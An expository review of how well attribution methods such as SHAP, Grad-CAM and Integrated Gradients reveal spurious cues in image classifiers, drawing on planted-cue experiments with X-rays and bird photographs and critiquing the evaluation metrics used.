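# Whether attribution methods reveal spurious cues the investigator does not already know about

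## Confirming a suspected cue and discovering an unsuspected one

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a text, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The scores for one input make up an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap over the image or shading over the words. Most of these methods were developed for neural networks, because people can't easily tell from a network's parameters how it turns an input into a prediction. One commonly recommended use of the maps is to find out whether a model relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data instead of on what its developers wanted it to recognise.

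Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who works on models that detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She receives a trained network that a hospital is about to use. The network bases its answers on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images, but she does not know this. Testing it on more images from the same source will not expose the problem, because the tag predicts the right answer there too. She can inspect attribution maps, but it is harder to determine whether they would lead her to discover the tag than whether they can highlight a tag at all.

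### What makes a cue spurious

The tag is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Statistics alone cannot identify one. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a spurious cue may match the label perfectly, and bases its own definition on the task. Under that definition, water behind a bird is spurious if the developer wants a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but relevant if the goal is to sort birds by habitat. Some spurious correlations, like the one between water and waterbirds, exist in the world. Others come from the way somebody collected the data, such as a photographer's signature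 that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

Researchers disagree about why a spurious cue is bad. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) discusses a pneumonia model that picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray. One can object that the token is irrelevant to the disease, that the model will fail at other hospitals, that no physician would diagnose this way, or that patients may come to harm. In an obvious case like the token, all four objections support the same conclusion, but they need not when the cue is a background or an image texture.

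A planted cue is a spurious cue that experimenters add to the data on purpose, so that they know the right answer. Training on this data is meant to produce a contaminated model, one that relies on the cue, which the experimenters compare with a clean model that does not. Adebayo and colleagues test for this reliance by adding the cue to cue-free inputs that the model does not assign to the cue's class, then measuring how often the prediction switches to that class. They count a model as contaminated if this rate is above 0.85, and as clean if the rate is below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the experiment.

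### How the methods arrive at their scores

The simplest method takes a gradient. An image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the input gradient

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

measures how much that score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. The resulting maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the gradient fluctuates sharply even between images that a person could not tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages the gradient maps:

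$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The averaged maps look cleaner, but that does not make them more accurate about the model. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the original noise might reflect how the network works.

Gradients have another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient there gives $x$ no credit. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, often an all-black image, to the actual input:

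$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, and the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. With a black baseline, the factor in front is zero for every black pixel, so a cue drawn in black cannot show up on its own pixels, however heavily the model depends on it.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes how the gradient is computed. During the backward pass, it blocks the signal at any ReLU unit where either the forward input or the incoming gradient is negative. The resulting images are sharp, but they no longer show a true gradient.

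Grad-CAM works near the end of the network, where the last convolutional layer holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map by $\alpha_k^c$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and keep the positive part of the sum:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

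This gives a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used, which software then stretches over the full image.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes many copies with some of the pieces missing. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each piece's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

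SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. When features are revealed one at a time, each one changes the expected prediction by some amount. A feature's score $\phi_i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders. The scores and $\phi_0$, the expected prediction before any feature is known, add up to the prediction, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so practical versions approximate the scores.

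Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up the output, but by sending it back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. In their basic rule a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ that feeds it the share

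$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is that neuron's activation and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection.

Each of these is a well-defined mathematical quantity, but calling it "importance" is an interpretation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this interpretation needs its own justification.

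Some of the studies also test two kinds of explanation that do not score parts of the input. TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the analyst specifies with example images. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to such models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), rank training examples by how much each affected a given prediction.

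### Two different jobs

Suppose the engineer already suspects that the tag is a spurious cue. She picks X-rays that have the tag, computes maps for the class associated with it, and checks whether the maps highlight it. This is confirmation of a known cue. In discovery, the cue is unknown, so she has to use the maps to find a candidate.

Attribution is least needed for confirming a suspected cue. As Zhou and colleagues note, anyone who knows the artifact can measure its effect directly by comparing the model's predictions on pairs of images with and without it. Attribution methods are especially promising because they might reveal a cue nobody thought to test. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for explanations for this reason, citing a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. They argue that such a leak is very hard to spot in the raw data and the predictions,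 but that the ID would appear among the reasons given in an explanation.

That argument is persuasive for a table with a column named "patient ID". For images such as the engineer's X-rays, it holds only if four conditions are met.

The X-rays she inspects have to contain the tag. If 2% of all the X-rays have it and she looks at 20 chosen at random, the chance that she sees no tag is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Adebayo and colleagues mention that she might still notice a problem, because a contaminated model's maps might look wrong even on inputs without the cue. She would then know that something was wrong, though not necessarily what.

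Next, the map has to mark the tag. For that, the investigator must be explaining the right class, and the method must be able to express the cue. A map shows where a cue is but doesn't identify it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the tone is everywhere. A model may also treat the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class, in which case a correct map would highlight an empty strip of image.

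She also has to recognise the mark as a fault. Highlighting on a printed tag is hard to misread, but a glow around the edge of a bone could be anatomy, image quality or noise. She needs to know what a radiologist would look at before she can call it a fault, so the disagreement over the word "spurious" becomes a practical problem here.

Finally, maps of sound models must not look the same. If the method highlights printed text whether or not the model uses it, a bright tag tells her nothing. What she learns depends on the ratio

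$$\frac{P(\text{map marks the tag} \mid \text{model relies on it})}{P(\text{map marks the tag} \mid \text{model does not rely on it})}$$

and at a ratio of 1 her opinion should not move. A map that marks a cue the model does not rely on is a false alarm. The engineer is badly placed to notice one, since she has a single model and no clean copy to compare it with. Sundararajan and colleagues make the related point that a strange map may come from a misbehaving model or from a misbehaving attribution method, and that the two are hard to tell apart.

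The experiments differ in which of these links they test. Scoring a map against the region where the experimenters put the cue tests whether the map marks the cue when it is present. Adebayo and colleagues compare maps from contaminated and clean radiograph models using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look that equals 1 for identical images. This comparison provides evidence about false alarms and about inputs without the cue. Testing recognition requires people, preferably participants who haven't been told which cues might be present. A good score on one link is weak evidence about the others, and much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from treating successful confirmation as successful discovery.

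### Why experimenters plant the cue

Attribution methods do sometimes reveal unsuspected cues in natural data. The pneumonia researchers noticed the metal token on heatmaps, and a well-known early case is a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. But these examples include only the successes, and nobody can count the cues that the maps failed to reveal. Zhou and colleagues reject direct evaluation on natural data because the correlations that the methods ought to find are by definition unknown, so the methods can't be scored on whether they find them.

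Even if one class has a watermark, a model might ignore it and learn the medical features instead. Zhou and colleagues address this by randomly flipping labels. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add the watermark according to the new label. Without the watermark, no model can expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original image carries no information about the label, so a model that scores far above 50% on a large test set must be using the watermark. Adebayo and colleagues leave the labels unchanged and rely on their switching test to show that the model uses the cue.

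Planted cues differ from natural ones in ways that probably make the methods' task easier than it would be in a hospital. Experimenters confine a planted cue to a definite region so that they know what the correct map looks like, whereas a natural cue may be spread thinly over the whole image. Natural cues also tend to sit beside features that matter, and a model may use a little of both. When labels are assigned by coin flip, the planted cue is the only feature that predicts the label. A failure on a planted cue is therefore more informative than a success. The experimenters also know the cue when they choose which images to explain and where to look on the map, so they are testing confirmation unless they withhold that knowledge from whoever inspects the maps.

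## Image tests scored against the planted region

The most direct way to test an attribution method is to plant a cue, train a model that depends on it, and measure how much of the attribution falls on the cue. The result sets an upper limit on what an investigator could discover from the map, since a map that doesn't mark the cue can't reveal it.

### Making sure the model depends on the cue

These scores mean little unless the model uses the cue. In an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues, a model learned to tell dogs from birds in images where the background also predicted the answer perfectly. They reasoned that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this data could reach high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

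Their random label flipping avoids this problem. Suppose the task is to distinguish two similar species of tern, with 1,000 training photographs of each. If the probability $r$ of keeping a label is 0.5, about 500 birds of each species end up in each class. The experimenters then put a watermark on every photograph in the new positive class. A model that identified every bird's species correctly would match only about half the new labels, while a model that looked only for the watermark could match them all.

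A model that ignores the watermark could also beat 50% by luck, but not by much. On 200 test photographs, the probability that it gets at least 190 right is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}$$

A model with 95% accuracy must therefore be using the watermark. At $r = 0.8$, a model that identified every tern correctly could reach 80% accuracy without the watermark. Accuracy well above 80% would then prove that the model uses the watermark, but it could be using the birds as well.

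The experimenters also have to define where the attribution should fall. A model can rely on the watermark's absence as well as its presence, so Zhou and colleagues use the *joint effective region*, which contains every pixel that any of the planted changes could alter, for images of both classes. If positive images had a watermark at the top and negative images had one at the bottom, the region would include both strips, since a model could use either to classify an image. If the watermark appears at random positions inside a rectangle, the region is the whole rectangle.

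Their score, the attribution percentage, is the share of all attribution that falls inside this region:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $F$ is the region, $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $D$ is the number of pixels. When the labels are assigned by coin toss, an almost perfect model gets its accuracy from this region alone, so the percentage should be close to 100 whether the region is large or small. A map of random scores would get a percentage equal to the region's share of the image. A result of 40% is therefore no better than chance if the region covers 40% of the image, but far better than chance if it covers 2%.

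### Results on bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers with the standard ResNet-34 architecture, each on a randomly chosen pair of easily confused bird species and one type of planted cue. The cue was blur around the edges of the photograph, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark with "IMG" followed by four random digits. Seventy percent of the models reached a test accuracy above 95%. For those models, they computed attribution maps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

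No method came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%, so the average pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as the average pixel outside it. Still, nearly a third of the attribution fell on parts of the photograph that could not explain the model's accuracy. SHAP's performance also depended strongly on the type of cue, and an investigator looking for an unknown cue doesn't know its type.

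The maps often highlighted the watermark's region better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the negative class when it detects no watermark, which leaves no particular region to highlight. Methods such as LIME have the added problem that they work by hiding parts of the image, which can remove a watermark but can't easily add one. A person who inspects only negative predictions could therefore get a misleading explanation of a model that depends entirely on the watermark.

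The experimenters used a further 100 models to test whether the methods could handle cues that are harder to see. They kept the region fixed and varied the cue's strength, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP assigned more attribution to larger watermarks, but the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. No method marked the faint cues reliably. This matters for discovery because people are more likely to need help finding a faint watermark than a large one, which they might notice just by scrolling through the photographs.

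Zhou and colleagues also tracked the models during training. With coin-toss labels, a model can become more accurate only by relying more on the cue, so the attribution percentage should rise with accuracy. It rose steadily only for SHAP on watermarks. For other methods and cues the trend was weak or noisy, so a change in the attribution map would not reliably show whether a model had begun to rely on a spurious cue.

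You can't tell from a cue's percentage of the attribution how conspicuous it would look. A tiny watermark with 30% would look bright, while a large blurred border with 70% might look faint and diffuse. The average attribution per pixel is a better guide. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, used it in an experiment with horses and zebras, where they put watermarks in random corners of the zebra photographs. Across the images, the watermark averaged 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051. They could make this comparison because they already had an outline of the watermark.

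### When the model also uses real features

If a model also uses real signs of disease, as a hospital's model probably would, it is less clear what the correct map looks like. Zhou and colleagues derive a range from the Shapley value, the same rule that SHAP uses. Let $a(S)$ be the model's accuracy when it has only the information in $S$, with $M$ for the planted region and $O$ for the rest of the image. The region's share of the credit is

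$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

For a perfect model on two equally common classes, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are 1 and $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5. The rest of the image can give an accuracy of at most $r$. After scaling the two shares to add up to 1, the planted region should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the attribution, which is 100% at $r = 0.5$, 70% at $r = 0.8$, and 50% when the labels are untouched ($r = 1$).

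They trained 120 models with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, all of which exceeded 95% accuracy. As expected, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose. The input gradient also followed the predicted range, but only for images that had the watermark. They found no such pattern for the other four cues, even with SHAP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, since the formula divides up accuracy over a whole dataset while SHAP divides up single predictions. Still, an investigator could not have told from these maps how much a model relied on the cue.

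In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) tested more complicated mixtures. Their images were black squares with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They chose the labels so that a network had to learn a particular rule, then checked on new images that it followed the rule. When the rule involved only one object, most methods put more than half of the attribution on that object on average. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation were among the exceptions. All the methods gave the relevant object a smaller share when an irrelevant one was also visible.

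The methods did worse when the rule combined several objects. Under one such rule, the network had to read the letter if the large box was absent, and otherwise ignore the letter and answer according to whether the small box was present. Most methods did well on images with the small box alone, where the letter decided the answer, but all of them clearly failed on images with the large box. Maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods in the study, highlighted practically every object under every rule, so a user could not have told the rules apart.

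A medical model might follow a rule of this kind, for instance by using a hospital tag only when the X-ray is ambiguous. Scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. They describe results from their artificial images as roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on performance in more complicated real settings.

### Planted artifacts in chest X-rays

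Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and planted one of three artifacts in the training data: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. They added the artifact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive cases and none of the negative cases. The test data contained the artifact in the same proportion, so the models' measured performance improved as the proportion rose and was almost perfect at 100%.

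Since Sun and colleagues did not randomise the labels, they needed another way to make sure that the artifact mattered. They scored only X-rays on which the predicted class changed when they added the artifact, up to 100 for each evaluation. Their first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artifact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|C \cap T_{10}|}{|C|}$$

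Here $C$ is the set of pixels that the artifact alters and $T_{10}$ is the top tenth of the map. A random map would score about 0.1. The second measure is the correlation between two maps of the same X-ray, one with the artifact and one without. If the artifact changes the model's answer, the map should change too, so a low correlation is better.

SHAP did very well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that their version of SHAP scores whole patches of the image. A small tag fits inside a patch, but a long thin line presumably crosses many patches that are mostly ordinary anatomy. Guided Backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artifact, so an investigator could learn little about the model from a highlighted tag on one of its maps. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a similar problem with watermarks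 for five attribution methods.

The comparison with uncontaminated training data has a weakness, though. Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of zero there because the model had no reason to learn the artifact. But they still score only the X-rays on which the artifact changes the prediction, so some attribution to it could be correct.

Attri-Net, a classifier with built-in explanations, gave the most balanced results. It turns the X-ray into a map for each disease, then uses a simple logistic regression to make the prediction from that map. In the examples Sun and colleagues examined, only Attri-Net showed the bright lines in a form people could interpret. This advantage is of limited use to someone who receives a finished network from a hospital, because Attri-Net cannot explain existing models. She would have to train an Attri-Net as a replacement, and it might not rely on the same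 features. Sun and colleagues noticed a possible difference of this kind. SHAP tended to highlight only the artifact in the conventional network, while Attri-Net's maps also highlighted features related to the disease.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior". For SHAP, "reliably" is too strong even when the investigator knows the cue, because SHAP had trouble with the lines. The larger problem is that both measures require knowing the artifact, though the paper describes it as unknown to the developer. An investigator can calculate confounder sensitivity only if she knows which pixels to count, and the correlation only if she can add or remove the artifact. She hardly needs an attribution map to confirm a cue she already knows about.

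A map can also score high on sensitivity without helping the investigator. In an image of 100,000 pixels, the top tenth contains 10,000. If the tag covers 1,000 pixels and all of them are in the top tenth, the score is a perfect 1, even though the other 9,000 pixels in the top tenth are outside the tag. Sun and colleagues deliberately do not penalise these, because the model may be using other parts of the image as well. This is sensible for checking whether the map includes the tag, but an investigator who has never heard of the tag has to pick it out from everything else. Nobody tried this in the experiment. The researchers judged the example maps themselves, knowing what they had planted, and left tests with other people to future work.

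A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes a little closer to discovery. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the positive cardiomegaly cases and looked at Attri-Net's *class centre*, a single image that summarises what the model looks for in a disease across the dataset. Attri-Net's confounder sensitivity was 0.747, and the text was legible in the class centre. Anyone who saw room information in a summary of heart disease would probably suspect a problem. Fainter text also appeared in the summary for edema, although the researchers had planted the tag only for cardiomegaly. They think this happened because the two conditions often occur together. When they trained the model to avoid the tag, the sensitivity fell to 0.002, but they had to specify which part of the image it should ignore. Legible text is also an unusually easy cue to recognise, and the researchers again call for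 studies with human users.

Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, adapted the approach to microscope slides of lymph nodes. Their model divides a slide into small tiles and computes a weight for each, and these weights form the map. The researchers planted text, blur or red pen marks in tiles from slides with cancer. As they altered more tiles, the maps generally shifted towards those tiles, but the results depended on the type of cue and on how many tiles and slides had it. Their main measure is lenient, because a map passes if altered tiles are more common among the 20% of tiles with the highest weights than on the whole slide. If half of a slide's tiles have pen marks, a map passes when 51% of the top tiles do, a difference that a pathologist would hardly notice.

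### Dry runs

Because the methods perform so differently on different cues, Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers analyse their actual model, they train other models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. An engineer with a set of knee X-rays could randomise the labels, stamp a tag on one class, train a network and compute the maps. If the maps miss the tag, she shouldn't be reassured when a map from the hospital's model shows nothing suspicious.

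She learns less from a successful dry run. SHAP would have passed one with Sun and colleagues' tags and then done poorly on their bright lines. Repeating the dry run with thin lines, blur, noise and fainter versions of each would give her a better idea of what the method tends to miss. But she can test only the cues she thinks of, so the results apply to an unknown cue only if it resembles one she tested.

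Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of AI-assisted lecture notes, trains a network to distinguish cats from automobiles, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile image. The network scores 98% on test images when the automobiles have the square and 63% when they don't, so it depends on the square. On images with the square, the highest point of the attribution map falls inside it 96% of the time for the input gradient and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. This never happens for a network trained without the square. These scores are close to perfect, but they come from checking 25 pixels chosen in advance, and Birchfield cautions that such tools expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

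## Explanations from clean and contaminated models compared

In all of these tests, the experimenters scored the map at a place they already knew. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to measure what an investigator could learn without that knowledge. They trained clean and contaminated models for the same task and compared the two models' explanations of the same images. They reasoned that if the explanations look alike on images without the cue, the explanations are unlikely to alert an investigator who doesn't know about it. Their paper also includes a study with 200 people, but no people took part in these comparisons.

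### How they built the models

The experiments used three sets of images. The first contains X-rays of children's hands, 12,282 of them for training, to be sorted into five stages from infancy to post-puberty. The second contains 5,778 training X-rays of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for osteoarthritis. The third contains photographs of ten dog breeds. The models were a small network with five convolutional layers and a ResNet-50.

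The planted cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a background blur, which the researchers call "non-visible". Each cue went with a single class, which was pre-puberty for the hands and grade 2 for the knees.

The *spurious score* is their name for the switching rate that separates contaminated models from clean ones:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

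Here $f(x)$ is the class the model predicts for a cue-free image, $x \oplus c$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the cue's class. If a model places 150 hand images outside the pre-puberty class and adding the tag moves 135 of them into it, the score is 0.9, which is high enough for the model to count as contaminated. The researchers trained five models per condition from different random seeds and averaged the results.

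The score shows that the tag can override the rest of the image, but not that the model ignores the bones. A contaminated model still has to learn some anatomy, because the tag doesn't help distinguish infancy from late puberty. The thresholds for clean and contaminated models also exclude every score between 0.1 and 0.85, where a hospital's model might fall if it used the tag only in doubtful cases. "Clean" refers only to the three planted cues. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the original data may contain other spurious cues, which their clean models could have learned.

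They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation because these four attribution methods had ranked highest on a spurious background in the same group's earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020).

### The three measures

$E_{\text{cont}}(x)$ and $E_{\text{clean}}(x)$ are the maps that a method produces for the contaminated and the clean model on a cue-free image $x$. $x^+$ is the image with the cue, and $g$ is the supposedly correct map, which is bright on the cue and dark elsewhere. All three measures use structural similarity.

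*Known-cue detection* asks whether the contaminated model's map matches the correct one when the cue is present:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{cont}}(x^+),\; g\big)$$

The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the two models on images without the cue:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{cont}}(x),\; E_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)$$

A high value is bad, because an investigator looking at the contaminated model would see roughly what a clean model would have shown her.

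The *false alarm measure* compares the two models on images with the cue:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{clean}}(x^+),\; E_{\text{cont}}(x^+)\big)$$

A high value is bad here too, since it suggests the clean model's map could lead someone to think the model relies on the cue. In a variant of this measure, Adebayo and colleagues compare the clean model's map with the correct map $g$ instead.

As a rule of thumb, they treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They justify these thresholds by noting that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 and even natural images score below 0.005.

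### Results for the hospital tag

For the input gradient on hand X-rays, the contaminated model's map had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct map when the tag was present (known-cue detection), which is moderate on the researchers' scale. The clean model's map was not far below, at 0.56. The two models' maps were only weakly similar to each other without the tag (0.37, the cause-for-concern measure) and moderately similar with it (0.51, the false alarm measure).

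Across the three sets of images, the scores for the tag ranged as follows:

| Method | Known-cue detection | Cause-for-concern | False alarm | Clean model's map against the correct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.51–0.71 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.42–0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.48–0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.45–0.68 | 0.41–0.77 |
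| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76–0.88 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.61–0.81 |

Known-cue detection was lowest on the knee images and highest on the dog images for all four methods. The pattern was similar for the stripes.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can detect the tag when the investigator knows about it, but also mark it for models that do not rely on it. They base the second conclusion on the last column, where every score is above 0.4. Guided Backpropagation detected a known cue best, but its maps for clean and contaminated models were also the most alike.

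These conclusions depend on how SSIM works. It compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. For windows $a$ and $b$, with mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the similarity is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. If both windows are completely black, everything except the constants is zero and the result is 1. Two maps therefore earn full marks wherever both are empty.

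The correct map for a small tag is almost entirely black. If the tag touches 3% of the windows, a map that is black everywhere, including on the tag, would score about 0.97 against it. Real gradient maps are noisy and score much lower, but they too can resemble the correct map by being dark outside the tag, whether or not they are bright on it. A similarity of 0.56 for the clean model is therefore not enough to show that its map marked the tag. This effect may also help explain why Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are unusually sharp, scores high in every column.

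A useful method's maps should be more similar to the correct map when the model relies on the tag, so comparing the first and last columns of the table is more informative. For the input gradient, similarity to the correct map was 0.09 higher for the contaminated models than for the clean models on both hands and knees. On dogs it was lower, at 0.71 for the contaminated models and 0.76 for the clean models. The largest increase for any method was 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands.

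These small gaps are discouraging, but they don't prove that the maps failed to distinguish the models. If two maps were identical except on the tag, and the tag touched 3% of the windows, their similarity could be about 0.97 even if one map highlighted the tag strongly and the other didn't highlight it at all, a difference a person might spot at once. The false alarm measure has the same limitation. Two models' maps could be similar because both mark the tag, or because both mark the bones. Zhou and colleagues' attribution percentage avoids this problem because it measures only the share of attribution in the planted region.

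### Results for the blurred background

The methods did much worse on the blur. Known-cue detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, even though the researchers knew exactly where the blur was. For the input gradient on hands, detection was 0.21, compared with 0.65 for the tag. The false alarm measure was 0.48, so the contaminated model's map resembled the clean model's map more than it resembled the correct one.

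Part of this drop may come from the measure. The correct map for a blurred background is presumably bright over much of the image, so a mostly dark attribution map will match almost none of it, even if it matches almost all of the tag's correct map. The choice of correct map can change the score greatly. In their 2020 test with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with two versions of the correct map, one uniformly bright over the background and one with the uneven background weights that the method itself produced when the animal was absent. Maps from VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 against the first and 0.98 against the second.

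The low scores for blur are still consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that no method reliably marked faint cues, but they don't measure how much worse the methods did on blur than on the tag.

The 2022 paper also contains conflicting numbers. Its appendix has three further tables for the hand X-rays, with different labels. One row appears to compare the contaminated model's map with the correct map. For blur, it gives 0.70 for the input gradient and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation, while the main results give 0.21 and 0.13. Four standard errors in another row match, exactly and in the same order, a row in the 2020 paper about clothing images, which may be a copying error. The lower values are safer to use because they agree with the researchers' description of the blur results.

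### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations that don't score pixels. For TCAV, a linear classifier learns to separate the analyst's example images of a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, from other images using the activations in one of the network's hidden layers, which gives a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. TCAV then measures how the score for class $k$ changes as the activations move in that direction:

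$$\nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $f_l(x)$ contains the activations at layer $l$ and $h_k$ turns them into the class score. For the hand X-rays, the researchers used the planted cues and six anatomical concepts that a radiologist would examine, including the wrist and several finger joints. A radiologist annotated the images for the anatomical concepts.

TCAV scores differed significantly between contaminated and clean models when the concept tested was the tag or the stripes, but not when it was the blur. TCAV also produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, because the clean models' scores did not indicate that those models relied on the cues.

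This only works if the investigator thinks to test for a hospital tag. The scores for the anatomical concepts alone did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model for any of the cues. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but an investigator who saw plausible scores for wrists and finger joints would have no reason to collect pictures of tags.

ACE, an automatic version of this approach, is meant to remove the need for a guess. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and treats each group as a possible concept. Adebayo and colleagues tested the first step and found that it isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They conclude that ACE may not be able to find hidden cues, but the 25% figure alone doesn't establish this for the tag. ACE groups segments from many images, so 100 tagged X-rays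 could still provide about 25 segments isolating the tag. The researchers did not report whether these would form a recognisable group, or whether ACE would rank that group as important. The problem is more basic for stripes and blur, because ACE can't group segments that it never cuts out.

The third kind of explanation ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. The influence of one training image on one test image is

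$$-\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{train}}$$

Here $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients of the model's error on the two images with respect to its parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The formula estimates how the error on the test image would change if the training image had slightly more weight in training. Because the formula requires a lot of computation and can be inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers applied it to linear models they had trained to imitate the original networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the originals.

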